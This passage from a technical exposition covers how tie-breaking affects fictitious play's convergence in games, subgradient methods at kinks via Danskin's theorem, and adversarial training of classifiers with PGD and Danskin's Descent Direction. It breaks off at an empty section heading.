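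Taylor's conditional oracles restrict these answers to limits of conditional probabilities from a sequence of distributions in which the agent takes each action with some small positive probability. Taking the $10 pays $10 in every one of these distributions, and therefore also in the limit, so the agent takes the $10.

With several agents, the answer depends on how their small probabilities of deviating are related. If Ann and Bob deviate independently, (up, left) and (down, right) both survive. When two copies of a program play the Prisoner's Dilemma, independent deviations lead to mutual defection. If both are expected to defect, a copy that cooperates still expects the other to defect, so it expects a payoff of 0 instead of 1. If the copies always deviate together, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1, so both cooperate.

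## Fictitious play and the effect of tie-breaking

The learning agents in the previous section update beliefs about whole programs, which no computer can do exactly. Fictitious play is a much simpler rule. In every round, each player counts how often the other has used each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. George Brown proposed it around 1950 as a method for computing equilibria. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that in two-player zero-sum games the frequencies converge to the set of equilibria, no matter how the players break ties. How fast they converge remained unclear for decades, partly because the answer can depend on the tie-breaking rule.

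### A trace of rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Each player scores each action by the total payoff it would have earned against all the opponent's past moves, then plays the action with the highest score. Suppose both players break ties in favor of rock first, then paper, then scissors. They start with the same scores and use the same rule, so they always make the same move. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the resulting pattern, in which each run of identical moves is two rounds longer than the last.

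| Rounds | Both players' move | Scores of rock, paper, scissors afterwards | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |
| 2–4 | Paper | −3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 5–9 | Scissors | 2, −4, 2 | 0.44 |
| 10–16 | Rock | 2, 3, −5 | 0.38 |
| 17–25 | Paper | −7, 3, 4 | 0.32 |
| 26–36 | Scissors | 4, −8, 4 | 0.22 |

Because both players have the same history, the duality gap of their frequencies equals twice the highest score divided by the number of rounds.

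The highest score grows slowly because an action scores zero against itself. While both players repeat an action, its score stays the same and another action's score catches up. The highest score can therefore rise only when the players switch actions, which happens less often as the runs get longer. After *n* runs the players have completed *n*² rounds, and the highest score is about 2*n*/3. At the end of each run of scissors, the gap after *t* rounds is exactly 4/(3√*t*), so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

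After 900 rounds, the players have used rock 31.1% of the time, paper 33.3% and scissors 35.6%, which is close to the equilibrium of one third each. Only the frequencies converge. The players never randomise, so an opponent who knew their rule could win every round.

The tie-breaking rule greatly affects how quickly the gap shrinks in this game. After round 3 the scores are −2, 1 and 1, so paper and scissors tie. The rule favours paper, so the players use it once more and scissors moves a point ahead. That extra round raises the highest score from 1 to 2. If ties instead go to the action the players did not use in the previous round, they switch to scissors at once, every later run lasts three rounds, and the highest score stays at 1 forever. The gap is then 2/*t*, which is 0.002 after 900 rounds, compared with 0.044 under the original rule.

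This remedy works because the payoffs are whole numbers, so one score exactly equals another before passing it. With typical payoffs, the scores cross between two rounds without being equal, so no tie-breaking rule can prevent the overshoot.

### Continuous time

Let *x* be the list of both players' frequencies after *n* rounds, and let *a* be their next pair of moves. The new frequencies are *x* + (*a* − *x*)/(*n* + 1), which means that *x* moves a fraction 1/(*n* + 1) of the way towards the latest moves. These steps shrink as the history gets longer, so the path increasingly resembles smooth motion towards the current best responses:

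d*x*/d*s* ∈ *B*(*x*) − *x*.

Here *B*(*x*) is the set of all profiles of best responses to *x*, including mixtures of tied actions. The formula is a **differential inclusion**, which allows the velocity to be any member of a set. Time *s* advances by 1/(*n* + 1) per round, so *n* rounds take about ln *n* units of time. A path can stay at *x* exactly when zero is an allowed velocity there, meaning *x* belongs to *B*(*x*), so the resting points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

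*Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2005) requires the sets of velocities to satisfy Kakutani's conditions on values and graph, and to grow at most linearly in *x*. Best-response sets meet these requirements, so every starting point has at least one solution and may have many.

One example shows why the velocity has to be a set. A point on a line moves left at speed 1 if it is to the right of 0, and right at speed 1 if it is to the left. At 0 it may have any velocity from −1 to 1. A path that starts at 1 reaches 0 after one unit of time and stays there, since zero is an allowed velocity. If a tie-breaking rule fixed the velocity at 0 to be 1, the path could not continue, because it could not stay at 0, and as soon as it moved right, its velocity would have to be −1. A discrete process with small steps would move back and forth across 0 with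 an average velocity close to zero, which is in the set of velocities allowed at 0.

Harris (1998), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play*, proved that continuous fictitious play reduces the gap at a rate of 1/*t* in zero-sum games. The gap is the most player 1 could earn against player 2's frequencies, minus the least player 2 could hold player 1 to, given player 1's frequencies. Suppose the current best responses are *i* and *j*. As the frequencies move towards *i* and *j*, both amounts move towards the payoff when *i* meets *j*. Each approaches it at a speed equal to the remaining distance, so the gap shrinks at a speed equal to its own size. It therefore falls like *e*⁻ˢ, which is 1/*t* because *s* is about ln *t*. Ewerhart and Valkanova (2016), in *Fictitious Play in Networks*, find the same rate in zero-sum networks of two-player games, regardless of network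 size.

In discrete play, the product of *t* and the gap also stays constant as long as the best responses do not change. When they change, a player usually reacts one round late and overshoots the tie, and each overshoot can raise the product. A continuous path can avoid this by turning exactly at the tie or by moving along it with a mix of the tied actions. In the rock-paper-scissors table, the product goes 2, 4, 4, 6, 8, 8, whereas continuous play would have kept it at 2 from the end of the first round.

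### What carries over to discrete play

Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin prove a theorem about discrete processes that follow a differential inclusion. The process must stay bounded, its steps must shrink to zero but add up to infinity, and any random noise must average out. The points that the process keeps approaching then form an "internally chain transitive" set, which is a compact set where one can travel from any point to any other by following solutions inside the set for long stretches, with arbitrarily small jumps between stretches. The theorem covers every tie-breaking rule because the inclusion allows every choice among tied actions.

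In zero-sum games, all solutions of the inclusion approach the set of equilibria, so discrete fictitious play does too. This gives another proof of Robinson's result. If all players have the same payoff function, that payoff never falls along a solution, and under mild conditions the frequencies again approach a connected set of equilibria. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it is consistent with discrete play converging much more slowly than continuous play.

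Researchers have applied this method well beyond its original setting. *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) uses it for games with several states. Vyas, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-type random game dynamics*, study people who arrive one at a time and each make a single choice, such as which queue to join, based on earlier choices. Ties go to the lowest-numbered option. The population can settle exactly where the best choice changes, and with more than two options it can also cycle. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics*, analyse agents who copy the highest earners. In a finite population, the shares playing each of two strategies can fluctuate forever, but these fluctuations vanish as the population grows.

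Fictitious play can approach the set of equilibria without settling on one of them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives the following example, where the numbers are player 1's payoffs and player 2 wants to keep them low.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1 | 0 | ¼ |
| **Down** | 0 | 1 | ¼ |

In equilibrium player 2 always plays Right, and player 1 may play Up with any probability from ¼ to ¾. Suppose player 1's frequency of Up is inside this range and Up has the higher score. Player 2 plays Right, which adds the same amount to both scores, so player 1 keeps playing Up until the frequency of Up exceeds ¾. Player 2 then plays Middle until Down has the higher score, and the frequency falls back towards ¼. The frequency swings between the two ends forever, and the total number of rounds played roughly triples with each swing. Moon proves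 that no tie-breaking rule can make the frequency converge in games of this kind, if player 1 starts without prior beliefs and every equilibrium policy in the range uses all of player 1's actions.

Tie-breaking alone can also cause such swings. If a player's two actions always tie, the first action's frequency converges to 1 if the player always picks it, and to ½ if the player tosses a fair coin. Moon also gives a rule under which the second action's frequency never converges. The player picks the second action if this frequency is 0 and the first action if it is 1. Otherwise, the player writes the frequency as a fraction in lowest terms and picks the second action if the numerator is odd and the first if it is even. The frequency then returns to ½ and to ⅔ infinitely often.

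### Karlin's conjecture

Robinson did not state a rate, but her proof implies that the gap is at most of order *t*^(−1/(*m* + *n* − 2)) when the players have *m* and *n* actions. With ten actions each, this bound is of order *t*^(−1/18), so reducing the gap tenfold might take 10¹⁸ times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is 1/√*t* in every zero-sum game.

The conjecture did not specify how players break ties. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, used this freedom to refute it. In their game, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if both choose the same one of *n* actions, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 therefore picks the action that player 2 has used most, and player 2 picks the one that player 1 has used least. An adversary who breaks all ties can slow convergence to *t*^(−1/*n*). With three actions,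 the adversary repeats the following cycle:

1. Player 1 has used all three actions equally often, and player 2 has used the third most. Player 1 repeats the third action while player 2 uses the other two, until all of player 2's counts are equal.
2. Both players use only the first two actions and follow a slow pattern from the two-action game, until player 1's counts are equal again.

Each cycle adds the gap of the two-action pattern to the total. The adversary can nest this cycle in a game with four actions, and repeat the nesting in larger games. Daskalakis and Pan simulated the same games with random tie-breaking and saw a rate of about 1/√*t*, which suggested that the adversary's tie-breaking caused the slower convergence.

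Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* that a fixed tie-breaking order restores the 1/√*t* rate in these games, and in all games where player 1 wins a positive amount for matching, even if that amount depends on the action. The product of *t* and the gap grows by at most a constant in each cycle, and each cycle lasts at least as many rounds as the value of that product. As in rock-paper-scissors, *n* cycles therefore take about *n*² rounds. They argued that Karlin's conjecture was probably true for fixed tie-breaking orders.

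Wang refuted this version too, with a game of ten actions per player. Every action ties in round 1, before the players have any history, but no ties occur later, and the gap still falls only like *t*^(−1/3). Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. The tenth is used only in round 1, to set the starting scores. The players use one copy for a while, then the next, and by the time they return to a copy, the payoffs between copies have undone much of the effect of earlier play in it. Each visit lasts about *t*^(2/3) rounds and raises the highest score by about *t*^(1/3), as if the players were starting the copy afresh.

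### Arbitrarily slow convergence without ties

In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) extended this to all smaller exponents. For every whole number *k* ≥ 2, they construct a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap falls like *t*^(−1/*k*). They prescribe the same first move for both players, and every later best response is unique. With 20 actions the rate is *t*^(−1/4), and with 76 it is *t*^(−1/8). They developed the construction and its proof with ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof has been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language.

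The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors. Phase *q* of that game uses each action about 3*q* times and raises the highest score by 1, so later phases raise it more slowly. The added actions keep returning play to shorter phases, where the score rises faster. The step from *t*^(−1/2) to *t*^(−1/3) works as follows:

1. In stage *q*, the players go through phases *q* to 2*q* − 1 of rock-paper-scissors. This takes about 13.5*q*² rounds and raises the highest score by *q*.
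2. A new action becomes the best response exactly when these phases end. Its payoffs copy those of the action that leads at the start of each phase, with a small correction that acts as a countdown. The players use it once.
3. Six further actions then take turns for a number of rounds proportional to *q*². The first three lower the scores of the older actions, and the other three raise them again. At the end, the differences between the rock-paper-scissors scores are those that belong to the start of phase *q* + 1, but all three scores are higher than before.

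Without the reset, the players would continue with phase 2*q*, in which each additional point takes about twice as many rounds as in phase *q* + 1. With the reset, *q* stages take about *q*³ rounds and raise the highest score to about *q*². The gap is therefore of order 1/*q*, or *t*^(−1/3). The enlarged game has the same kind of phases as the original, so repeating the step changes the rate from *t*^(−1/3) to *t*^(−1/4), and so on. The payoffs never change during play. The first move creates small differences in the starting scores, which eliminate the remaining ties.

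| Source | Zero-sum games | Tie-breaking | Gap after *t* rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson's proof | All, with *m* and *n* actions | Any | At most order *t*^(−1/(*m* + *n* − 2)) |
| Daskalakis and Pan | Matching one of *n* actions | Adversarial | Order *t*^(−1/*n*) |
| Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono | Matching, with positive prizes | Fixed order | At most order *t*^(−1/2) |
| Wang | One game with 10 actions | No ties after round 1 | Order *t*^(−1/3) |
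| Abernethy and colleagues | Games with (*k* + 1)² − 5 actions | No ties after round 1 | Order *t*^(−1/*k*) |

**Ties can make fictitious play slower, but it can also be slow for other reasons.** In the matching games, the adversary's tie-breaking choices account for the whole difference between the rates *t*^(−1/2) and *t*^(−1/*n*). In the last two rows of the table, the players have no tie-breaking choices left after round 1, so a better tie-breaking rule would not help. Play is slow there because discrete steps overshoot at every switch and the payoffs lead to many switches that slow convergence.

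The games without ties in which play converges slowly are highly engineered, and no one knows how common such slow convergence is. Karlin's conjecture is still open for games with random payoffs, where simulations suggest a rate of about 1/√*t*. It is also not known how slowly play without ties can converge for a given number of actions. The exponent in the convergence rate shrinks like one over the square root of the number of actions in the 2026 construction, and like one over the number of actions under Daskalakis and Pan's adversarial tie-breaking.

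### Games that are not zero-sum

Outside zero-sum games, tie-breaking can decide which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose Ann and Bob play a coordination game that gives each of them 1 at (up, left) and (down, right), and 0 otherwise. They start with (up, right). Each best-responds to the other's move, so they play (down, left) next. Each has now seen the other play both actions once, so their own actions tie. If ties go to up and left, they play (up, left) from then on. If Ann's ties go to up and Bob's to right, they repeat the first two rounds forever. Their frequencies then converge to ½, the mixed equilibrium, but they get 0 in every round, while the equilibrium gives each an expected payoff of ½.

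Tie-breaking can determine whether the frequencies approach an equilibrium. In 1961 Koichi Miyasawa proved that, under one tie-breaking rule, they do so in every game with two players and two actions each. *A 2×2 Game without the Fictitious Play Property*, published by Dov Monderer and Aner Sela in 1996, presents a game of this size in which the frequencies may not approach an equilibrium if the players can break ties as they like.

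A simple game shows how this can happen. Player 1 always gets 0. Player 2 gets 1 for showing the same side of a coin as player 1, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 is therefore always indifferent. It shows Head until its frequency of Head reaches 0.6, then Tail until that frequency falls to 0.4, then Head again, and so on. Player 2 shows whichever side player 1 has shown more often so far. Each swing lengthens the history by half, so player 2's frequency of Head never settles either and ends up swinging between about 0.4 and 0.6. Whenever player 1's frequency is at 0.6, player 2's is at about 0.52, but an equilibrium would require it to be 1, and player 2 could gain about 0.1 by always showing Head. If player 1 instead always broke ties in favour of Head, both frequencies would converge to 1, which is an equilibrium.

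Such failures occur only with exceptional payoffs. In generic games with two actions per player, fictitious play converges under every tie-breaking rule, and Ulrich Berger extended this result in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games* to games where one player has two actions and the other can have more. However, convergence can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case, even in potential games, where a single function gives every player's gain from deviating.

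When each player has three actions, fictitious play can fail to converge even without ties. In Lloyd Shapley's 1964 game, player 1 gets 1 for matching player 2's action, and player 2 gets 1 for playing 2 against 1, 3 against 2 or 1 against 3. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. Fictitious play instead cycles through (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 1), staying at each pair for a run of consecutive rounds. Each run eventually becomes about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so it makes up about a third of the history by the time it ends, and the frequency of every action keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

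In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, each run is only two rounds longer than the last, so its share of the history shrinks to zero and the frequencies converge. The players in Shapley's game earn more in the cycle than in equilibrium. Each round of the cycle has a winner, so their combined payoff is 1, compared with an average of ⅔ in equilibrium. *A closed-measure approach to stochastic approximation* (2021) describes similar cycles, called Shapley polygons, in generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors.

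### Training methods built on best responses

Several methods for training game-playing agents replace the exact best response with a learned one. In neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, one network learns a best response by reinforcement learning and another learns to imitate the agent's average past behaviour. The method called policy-space response oracles keeps a list of policies for each player. It repeatedly computes a mixture of each player's listed policies, trains a new best response to the other players' mixtures, and adds that response to the player's list. DeepMind used a variant of fictitious self-play to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II.

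When several policies are equally good, the random seed, starting parameters and exploration determine which one training returns. Together they act as a tie-breaking rule that nobody chose, and this rule affects which policy enters the average or the list, and so what later policies learn to beat. Training noise makes exact ties rare, but the results of Wang and of Abernethy and colleagues show that an average of best responses can converge slowly even without ties. Those results concern exact best responses in small payoff tables, so they do not predict how fast any particular neural system learns.

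### Almost greedy fictitious play

Fictitious play, which is also a form of the Frank–Wolfe optimisation method, always moves a fraction 1/(*t* + 1) of the way towards the current best responses. A greedy version instead chooses the fraction that minimises the duality gap. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) shows that ties can stop this version. Suppose both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors. The best response is paper and the best fraction is ⅔, so both players move to one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors are now tied as best responses. If the tie-breaking rule picks paper again, any move towards it increases the gap, so the best fraction is zero and the players are stuck. On a computer, the method escaped only because rounding errors made the fractions a few billionths too large, which broke the tie.

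Their **almost greedy** version makes this accident part of the method by requiring every step to be at least some small δ. A step of size δ may increase the gap slightly, but it separates actions that were tied, so the next step can reduce the gap. Choosing the tied action that the players have not just used would also work here. Markakis and Santorinaios conjecture that greedy play then takes steps of ⅔, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, with a rate of 1/*T* after *T* steps. The earlier trace with runs of three rounds confirms this, because the first greedy step covers the two rounds of paper and each later step covers one complete run.

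For general zero-sum games, they state a rate of 1/(κ*T*), down to a floor of order √(δ/κ), where κ depends on the game. Their proof has a gap because it treats κ as a lower bound on the ratio of the best action's lead over the runner-up to the duality gap, but the paper defines κ as the supremum of that ratio. Using the infimum instead would not repair the proof, since near a tie the lead can be arbitrarily close to zero while the duality gap is large.

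The experiments are more convincing. In games with random payoffs and 50 or 500 actions per player, the gap fell roughly in proportion to the number of actions divided by *T*. Each step takes more computation than in ordinary fictitious play because the method searches for the best fraction, but it needs far fewer steps. In a random game with 50 actions, it reduced the gap to 10⁻⁴ in just over 4 seconds on a home computer, while ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds. The expected floor also appeared in rock-paper-scissors with δ = 10⁻⁴, where the gap stopped falling slightly below 0.01.

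## Subgradient methods when several replies are worst

In fictitious play, each player responds to what the other has done so far. A more cautious agent prepares for the opponent's best reply to the policy it is about to adopt, so it minimises its maximum loss over the opponent's possible replies. By Berge's theorem, this maximum changes continuously with the agent's policy, but it generally has a kink where two replies tie for worst. At a kink, the tied replies give different gradients, so gradient descent has no single gradient to follow.

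### Danskin's theorem

Let *w* be the agent's policy or parameters, *r* the opponent's reply and ℓ(*w*, *r*) the agent's loss. The worst-case loss is *f*(*w*) = max ℓ(*w*, *r*) over all replies *r*. Suppose the set of replies is compact, ℓ is continuous, and its gradient in *w* exists and is continuous in *w* and *r* together. John Danskin proved in the 1960s that, under these conditions, the slope of *f* at *w* in a direction *d* is the largest value of *d* · ∇ℓ(*w*, *r*) among the replies that tie for worst at *w*.

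When only one reply is worst, *f* has an ordinary gradient, which the agent can compute by holding that reply fixed. When several replies tie for worst, a step changes the loss from each at a different rate, and the loss that rises fastest becomes the new maximum.

If ℓ is convex in *w* for every reply, the worst-case loss *f* is also convex. A **subgradient** of *f* at *w* is a vector *g* such that *f*(*z*) ≥ *f*(*w*) + *g* · (*z* − *w*) for every *z*. The theorem then implies that the subgradients at *w* are exactly the weighted averages of the gradients at the tied replies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses this form of the theorem for a Gaussian model, after a change of parameters.

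An agent chooses *x* and *y*, and its opponent chooses which of two expressions applies, *x* + 2*y* or *x* − 2*y*. The agent's worst case is the larger of the two, *x* + 2|*y*|. The expressions are equal wherever *y* = 0, and their gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2). The agent starts at (1, 0), where the worst case is 1, and moves by −0.1 times some vector.

| Vector | New point | *x* + 2*y* | *x* − 2*y* | Worst case |
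|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (0.9, −0.2) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| (1, −2) | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Their average, (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A step that uses the gradient of only one tied reply makes the other reply worse. The worst case rises by three times the step size, however small the step is. It rises whenever the gradient used has a negative inner product with the gradient of another tied reply, and here (1, 2) · (1, −2) = −3.

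An even average does not always work either. If the gradients are (1, 4) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 1.5), and a step against it raises the second loss. The agent should instead use the shortest vector among all the weighted averages. Here that is (1, 0) again, with weights of one fifth and four fifths. The inner product of this shortest vector with every tied gradient is at least its squared length, since otherwise mixing in a little more of that gradient would make it shorter. A small step against it therefore lowers all the tied losses. If the shortest vector is zero, *f* has no negative slope in any direction, and a convex *f* is at its minimum.

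### Why any tied reply will do in convex problems

The subgradient method uses any subgradient, such as the gradient at whichever tied reply a solver returns, rather than looking for this special average. The worst case may go up, but a small enough step still brings the agent closer to the minimum. If *x* must be at least 0, the minimum in the example is at (0, 0). The step from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.2) raises the worst case from 1 to 1.3 but lowers the squared distance to the minimum from 1 to 0.85.

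The standard guarantee follows from keeping track of that distance. Let *z* be a minimiser, η the step size, *R* a bound on the initial distance to *z*, and *G* a bound on the length of the subgradients. After one step the squared distance is

|*w* − η*g* − *z*|² = |*w* − *z*|² − 2η *g* · (*w* − *z*) + η²|*g*|².

1. By the definition of a subgradient, *g* · (*w* − *z*) is at least *f*(*w*) − *f*(*z*). Each step therefore lowers the squared distance by at least 2η(*f*(*w*) − *f*(*z*)) − η²*G*².
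2. The squared distance starts at no more than *R*² and cannot become negative, so over *T* steps these reductions add up to at most *R*².
3. Dividing by 2η*T* shows that the average excess of *f* over its minimum is at most *R*²/(2η*T*) + η*G*²/2.
4. With η = *R*/(*G*√*T*), this bound equals *RG*/√*T*. Since *f* is convex, its value at the average of the points visited is no higher than the average of its values.

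If a step leaves the permitted set, the agent moves to the nearest permitted point. When the set is convex, this move doesn't take the agent further from *z*. The argument doesn't depend on how ties are broken, so **the guarantee holds even if an adversary breaks them**.

With a fixed step of 0.1 and ties going to *x* + 2*y*, the agent in the example moves from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.2), then to (0.8, 0), and so on. Each pair of steps uses both gradients, which has the same effect as two steps along their average. Once *x* reaches 0, the agent alternates between (0, 0) and (0, −0.2). The average of these points has a worst case of 0.2, just below the bound of η*G*²/2 = 0.25. To guarantee an error of 0.01, the agent would need 50,000 steps with η = 0.002.

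If the opponent's reply is always within ε of the worst one, the final error grows by at most ε. But a search for the worst reply can get stuck far from it. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case where such a reply gives a zero gradient, so training stops.

### Zero-sum games and the Frank–Wolfe method

In a zero-sum game, player 1 can use this method to minimise the most that player 2 can win. Suppose player 1 has *n* actions and all payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The gradient for a given reply lists player 2's payoff from that reply against each of player 1's actions, so its Euclidean length is at most √*n*. If player 1 starts with equal probabilities, every other mixture is less than 1 away. After *T* rounds, the most that player 2 can win against player 1's average policy is therefore within √(*n*/*T*) of the minimum. With ten actions, 100,000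 rounds guarantee an error of at most 0.01.

The average of player 2's replies is also a nearly optimal policy. The distance argument holds for any comparison policy *z*, not just the minimiser, and shows that player 2's average winnings exceed what the same replies would have won against *z* by at most √(*n*/*T*). When *z* is player 1's best response to player 2's average reply, it follows that the duality gap of the two average policies is also at most √(*n*/*T*).

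In Matching Pennies, let *p* be player 1's probability of showing Head. Player 2 wins 2*p* − 1 on average by showing Tail and 1 − 2*p* by showing Head. Suppose player 1 starts at *p* = 0.6 and changes *p* by 0.1 each round, and player 2 shows Tail when the two replies tie. Then *p* falls to 0.5 and 0.4 and keeps alternating between those values, while player 2 alternates between Tail and Head. The frequencies of player 2's moves approach the equilibrium mixture, although player 2 never randomises. Player 1's average *p* approaches 0.45, against which player 2 could win 0.1 a round. Smaller steps reduce this loss.

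Fictitious play can be much slower, as the previous section described, because it jumps to a best response instead of taking a small step. It is closely related to a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 for minimising a smooth function over a convex set. Each step of that method replaces the function with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the point in the set that minimises the approximation, and moves part of the way towards it.

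If two players have the same payoff function, fictitious play is exactly the Frank–Wolfe method applied to the negative of that payoff. The gradient of the payoff with respect to each player's probabilities lists the payoffs that player's actions would earn against the other player's action frequencies. Frank–Wolfe therefore moves each player towards a pure best response, as fictitious play does.

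In a zero-sum game, player 1 minimises a function with kinks, and the plain Frank–Wolfe method can fail on such functions. Suppose an agent picks a point (*x*, *y*) in a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and its loss is the larger of *x* and *y*. The lowest possible loss is −0.707, at (−0.707, −0.707). The gradient for a single worst reply is (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the method only moves towards (−1, 0) or (0, −1). If it starts at one of those points, it stays on the line segment between them, where the loss is never below −0.5.

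Fictitious play avoids this problem because player 1 responds to all of player 2's past moves, not only the latest one. This amounts to a Frank–Wolfe step that uses the average of all past subgradients. In the disc, that average approaches (½, ½), which directs the agent towards the best point.

### Adversarial training

Changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give wrong answers. Adversarial training treats this as a game. For each training image, an adversary looks for the permitted change that raises the classifier's loss most, and the classifier then takes a gradient step on the changed image. The adversary usually searches by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds the limit.

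*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) justifies this method with a corollary of Danskin's theorem. The corollary states that the negative gradient at any one worst-case change, if it isn't zero, is a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. The function *x* + 2|*y*| shows that this is false when several changes tie. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) identifies the error and gives a counterexample. Lecture slides by its co-author Cevher (2023), *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, give the simple counterexample |*x*|, which is the maximum of *x*δ over δ between −1 and 1. At *x* = 0 every δ ties. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step to the left, along the negative gradient, raises the maximum.

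Exact ties are probably rare in a neural network, but near ties cause the same trouble. At *y* = 0.01, the function *x* + 2|*y*| has an ordinary gradient, (1, 2), yet a gradient descent step raises its value if the step size is above about 0.013. Near ties also seem to be common. In the seminar slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher reports that searches from different starting points for the worst change to the same image ended at clearly different changes, with similar losses that were all far above the loss on the original image.

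Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which finds several strong changes and uses the shortest weighted average of their gradients. In tests on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. The networks in these tests used smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a network's internal signals. PGD still did better with batch normalisation and ReLU, the usual kinked activation function, and they write that current theory can't explain why.

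Cevher remarks that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter". The convex theory suggests this may be because successive steps respond to different changes, and their effects average out even if some steps raise the worst case. This is an analogy rather than a proof, because the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters.

Later experiments cast doubt on some of DDi's apparent benefits. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, applied it to language models that classify text. When an attack replaced words in film reviews, accuracy was 20% for an ordinarily trained model, 27% for a PGD-trained model and 61% for a DDi-trained model. However, the DDi model was almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, which gave the attack little information about which replacements were helping. When Raina and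 colleagues ran the attack on a copy with more realistic confidence levels and tested the original model on the resulting texts, its accuracy fell to 23%.

The overconfidence came from DDi's rescaling of every gradient to length 1, which is unrelated to ties. Ordinary training with the same rescaling also seemed robust, with 53% accuracy, but this fell to 21% under the corrected attack. When DDi used five or seven search steps for each change during training instead of three, its accuracy after the correction was about 31%, which suggests a real but much smaller gain. Averaging over five changes instead of three did not raise accuracy further. Raina and colleagues tested only text classifiers, so the gains on CIFAR10 may still be real.

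Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), some of whom had earlier worked on DDi, argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that adversarial training has a more basic flaw. The adversary maximises a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With ten classes, for example, one change might give the correct class a probability of 0.11 and every other class less, so the classifier is still right but the loss is 2.2. Another might give the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the classifier is wrong but the loss is only 0.7. An adversary that maximises the loss will choose the first change, even though only the second causes a mistake.

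They instead let the adversary maximise the lead of a wrong class over the correct one, while the classifier still minimises cross-entropy. On CIFAR10, according to results in Cevher's slides, this method reached about the same peak robustness as PGD training and lost less of it by the end of training. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell from 47% at its best to 40% at the end of training, while the new method's fell from 45.7% to 45.4%. The adversary and classifier no longer have exactly opposed goals, so changes that tie for the adversary can differ in how much they hurt the classifier.

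Theoretical work still often assumes there are no ties. For example, *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) requires a unique worst change for every model and training example, and leaves the general case, which would use subgradients, to future work.

### What software returns at a kink

Machine-learning software computes gradients by **automatic differentiation**, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. At a kink, the software follows a convention. For example, it usually takes the slope of ReLU(*t*) = max(*t*, 0) to be 0 at *t* = 0.

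The convention acts as a tie-breaking rule, and its effect depends on how the program is written. If the program computes *x* + 2|*y*| as *x* + 2 ReLU(*y*) + 2 ReLU(−*y*), the software returns (1, 0) at *y* = 0, and stepping against this vector lowers the worst case. If the program picks the larger of *x* + 2*y* and *x* − 2*y* and differentiates only that expression, the software returns (1, 2) or (1, −2), and stepping against either vector raises the worst case.

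Francis Clarke introduced the usual generalisation of subgradients to non-convex functions in 1975. A **Clarke subgradient** at a point is any average of limits of ordinary gradients at nearby points. For |*t*| at 0, these are all the numbers from −1 to 1. For a worst-case loss that meets Danskin's conditions, they are again the averages of the tied gradients, but the method is no longer guaranteed to reach a minimum.

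Automatic differentiation sometimes returns a vector that is not even a Clarke subgradient. The function ReLU(*t*) − ReLU(−*t*) equals *t*, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At *t* = 0, however, the software returns 0, so a gradient method that started there would never move.

Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning*, explain why such errors rarely matter. They model the software's possible outputs as a correspondence. It may contain wrong values at kinks, but it still gives the function's correct total change along any smooth path. In the example, a path either crosses 0 in an instant or rests there, so the wrong slope at 0 adds nothing to the total. Such outputs agree with the true gradient except on a set of measure zero. In *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*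 (2020), they show that common training methods with a random starting point avoid the false resting points with probability 1.

### Agents with a cost limit

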